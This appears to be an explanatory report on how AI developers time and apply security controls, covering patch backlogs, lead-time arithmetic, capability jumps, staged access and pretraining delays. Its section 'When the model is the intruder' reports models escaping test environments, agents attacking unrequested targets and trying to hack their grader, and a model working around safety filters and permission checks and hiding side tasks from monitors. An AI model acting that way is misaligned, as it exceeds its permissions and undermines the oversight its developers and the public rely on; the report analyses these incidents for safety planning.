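The same abilities help people repair software. In its first public benefit report, Anthropic (2026) says defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software. Defenders have advantages over attackers. A software maker has the source code and can fix a flaw once for all its customers, while an attacker may have to break into each customer separately.

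Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until somebody repairs it. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws a month in a group of programs whose maintainers can repair 600. After a year, 4,800 known flaws remain open, and an attacker with a similar model may find many of them. Finding flaws twice as fast would only add to the backlog. Funding maintainers, or using AI to write and test repairs, would do more good.

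Users must then install the repairs, and attackers can learn where to look once a flaw is published. In the OpenEMR case, attacks began within 24 hours of publication. The strictest deadline in CISA's June 2026 directive is three days, so an agency could meet it and still be exposed for two days. Owners of systems that can't be reached from the internet have more time, because an attacker must first find another way in. Controls that work even when the software has unknown flaws become more valuable as AI finds flaws faster.

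### How early to start building

Many strong controls take so long to build that work on them has to begin while the danger still looks small. A simple rule can illustrate how early. Suppose a dangerous ability can be measured on one scale and doubles every *d* months. Building the control takes *L* months, and testing takes *E* months to show how capable the newest model is. To finish in time, the developer must start *L* + *E* months before the ability becomes dangerous. At that point, the ability is this fraction of the dangerous level:

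2^(−(L + E)/d)

If a control takes 12 months to build and 3 to test, and the ability it guards against doubles every 6 months, the ability will double 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 times before the control is ready. Work must therefore start when the ability is at 2^(−2.5), or about 18%, of the level that requires the control. If the ability doubles every 4 months, work must start at about 7%.

| Building time | Testing delay | Start at, if ability doubles every 6 months | Start at, if it doubles every 4 months |
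|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 50% | 35% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 35% | 21% |
| 12 months | None | 25% | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 3 months | 18% | 7% |
| 36 months | 3 months | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Work on a software filter that takes three months to build can wait until the model is about halfway to the danger point. But work on a secure data centre that takes three years to build has to start before there is any visible sign of danger, because a model at 1% of a dangerous ability looks harmless. The table also shows that saving a month in testing helps as much as saving a month in building, and it is probably cheaper.

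The rule is only an illustration, since no developer has a single scale of danger with a known limit, and nobody knows next year's doubling time. It is better for comparing plans than for choosing a date. For example, the draft SL5 standard calls for companies to prepare the slow parts now so that they can activate full protection within six months. If the ability doubles every six months, cutting the remaining work from 12 months to 6 raises the latest starting point under the rule from 18% to 35% of the limit. The company can then wait for better evidence before it accepts the most disruptive security measures.

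### Why jumps defeat safety buffers

A safety buffer does the same job as the rule by making a company act while a model is still some distance from a threshold. The buffer needs to be large enough to cover the time the control takes to build. At ninefold growth a year, Anthropic's original sixfold buffer would last about ten months, or about five if the pace of progress doubled. Neither is long enough for a control that takes 3 months to decide on and 12 to build.

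A larger buffer can solve that problem if progress is smooth, but progress may be uneven. Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend on the index Anthropic uses to track its models, which combines many tests. Later models have improved from that higher level at roughly the old rate. Anthropic interprets this as a single jump rather than a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

Even a single jump in capability can leave too little time to build a control. Suppose a model has 12.5% of a dangerous ability, and that share doubles every six months. The developer expects it to reach 100% in 18 months and plans to start soon on a control that takes 12 months to build. Then the next model jumps to 50%, which leaves six months. Even if the developer starts that day, the control will be six months late.

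A developer could allow for a fourfold jump by dividing every starting point by four, so 18% would become about 4%. It would then spend heavily on distant dangers, some of which would never arrive. The next jump may also be larger or smaller than fourfold. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant abilities will "change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its assessment.

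Developers can best handle sudden jumps in capability by preparing more controls in advance and testing models during training, while they can still stop it. These measures don't fully solve the problem, but a company with a half-built secure facility has far better options after a jump than one with only a plan.

### When the model is the intruder

A capable AI model, unlike the usual contents of a vault, might help someone break out of the system that holds it. In 2026, several models did something similar during tests.

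On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because an outside company had set up a test environment incorrectly. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In all cases, the testers had turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards to see what it could do.

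Anthropic blames both weak operational security and the models' behaviour. The models reasoned towards conclusions that suited them and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The distinction matters for choosing a control, because better test environments would have prevented the first three incidents but not the institute's, where the model misused internet access it had been given.

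A more serious incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In Amodei's account, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from the head of a competing company, though he applies the lesson to his own company too. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from Google, Meta and other companies also escaped from test environments that summer.

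Such behaviour seems rare per test. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a letter that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. Three incidents in that many runs is about 1 in 47,000, and at that rate ten million runs would produce more than 200. The real rate could be very different, because it depends on the tasks and on how well the testers isolate the model. The office also complained that Anthropic had not confirmed that these were the only three incidents.

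Models sometimes get around controls in ordinary work too. Anthropic found that in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored responses, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or started other agents with permission checks off. The model was trying to finish the user's task and did not appear to have a goal of its own. It was also among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which the company regards as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

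A developer can treat such a model as an insider, giving it narrow permissions and requiring a second approval for dangerous actions. The developer has some advantages over an employer who suspects an employee, because it can record everything the model does, repeat the same situation thousands of times and shut the model down. But a human insider's abilities usually change slowly, whereas each new model may be much better at finding gaps in the same controls.

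### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI in important roles from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said recent incidents had made it less certain. Those incidents gave it information that its planned assessments had not, which is a good reason to count escapes and near misses as evidence about severity.

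Outside reviewers could check only part of the reasoning. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Since then, Anthropic has given METR and other outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Access to logs and staff should let them test claims they previously could only read in a document.

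### Upgrading before the evidence is clear

If a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can treat the model as though it has. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1 for the threshold on known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but still gave it wider biological safeguards than weaker models have.

Precaution makes most sense when a control is cheap. In a hypothetical example, a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of expected harm, which either of two controls would prevent. A $20 million filter is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%, while a $500 million isolated network is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%. Experts who put the chance between 5% and 40% would all buy the filter, but none would buy the network on these grounds alone. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous therefore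 does little to delay filters, but it can delay the most expensive security indefinitely.

Anthropic says its doubts about whether models have crossed a threshold have also made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to respond.

Precautions inconvenience users, and Anthropic accepts that its cybersecurity filters block some harmless requests. Precautions can also leave a route to the model uncovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not cover these contractor chats until April 2026. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and Anthropic knows more about them, so the added risk was probably modest. But the gap lasted eleven months and, like UnitedHealth's unprotected portal, shows that a company can decide to use a control without applying it everywhere.

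### Staged access

A company can also release a model to different people at different times, so that defenders can use its strongest abilities before most attackers can. Anthropic, for example, sells the same model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions and is available only to people and organisations the company has vetted.

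The value of giving trusted companies early access to a model depends on how fast they can fix the flaws it finds. If they get the model 60 days early but need 90 days for repairs, attackers have a month to exploit the remaining flaws. Vetting can also fail, as it did when unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

Staged access gives less protection against theft or harmful behaviour by the model itself, because the weights exist from the day training ends. Anthropic has no plans to release an internal model it calls Model 2, but its staff use it heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios. The company has sometimes staged internal access too. Amodei says it delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring and controls. Staging internal access is a better match for risks that start inside the company.

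### What a delay can buy

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if its progress by January was not good enough.

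Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks that figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay.

Anthropic also plans to experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next ones. Amodei suggests that a law could require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Lifland's figures below are for two earlier milestones. He assumes that the wait applies to every new model.

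| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

The waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The two sets of estimates come from the same underlying model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the medians come from wide ranges.

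The pretraining delay does more to secure one particular model than to slow the whole field. A delay of two or three days hardly matters to a company that needs 15 months to prepare a control, but Anthropic's engineers get six more weeks to protect the weights before those weights exist. The extra time lets them finish before training starts if the remaining work takes five weeks, but it isn't nearly enough if the work takes a year.

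Amodei calls the delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well be expensive for Anthropic but have little effect on when the world gets dangerous AI. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock point out that his current proposals would provide far less time than that.

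Governments could slow development further in two main ways. They could block the training or release of a model until its safeguards match its abilities, which Amodei prefers because it rewards companies for building safer systems. Or they could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which Lifland prefers. Amodei's option fits protection to risk more closely, but it requires regulators to judge abilities that developers have trouble measuring. A limit on computing power is easier to check.

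Either would be hard for one country to sustain. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he opposes a full pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would want the United States to resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing its lead.
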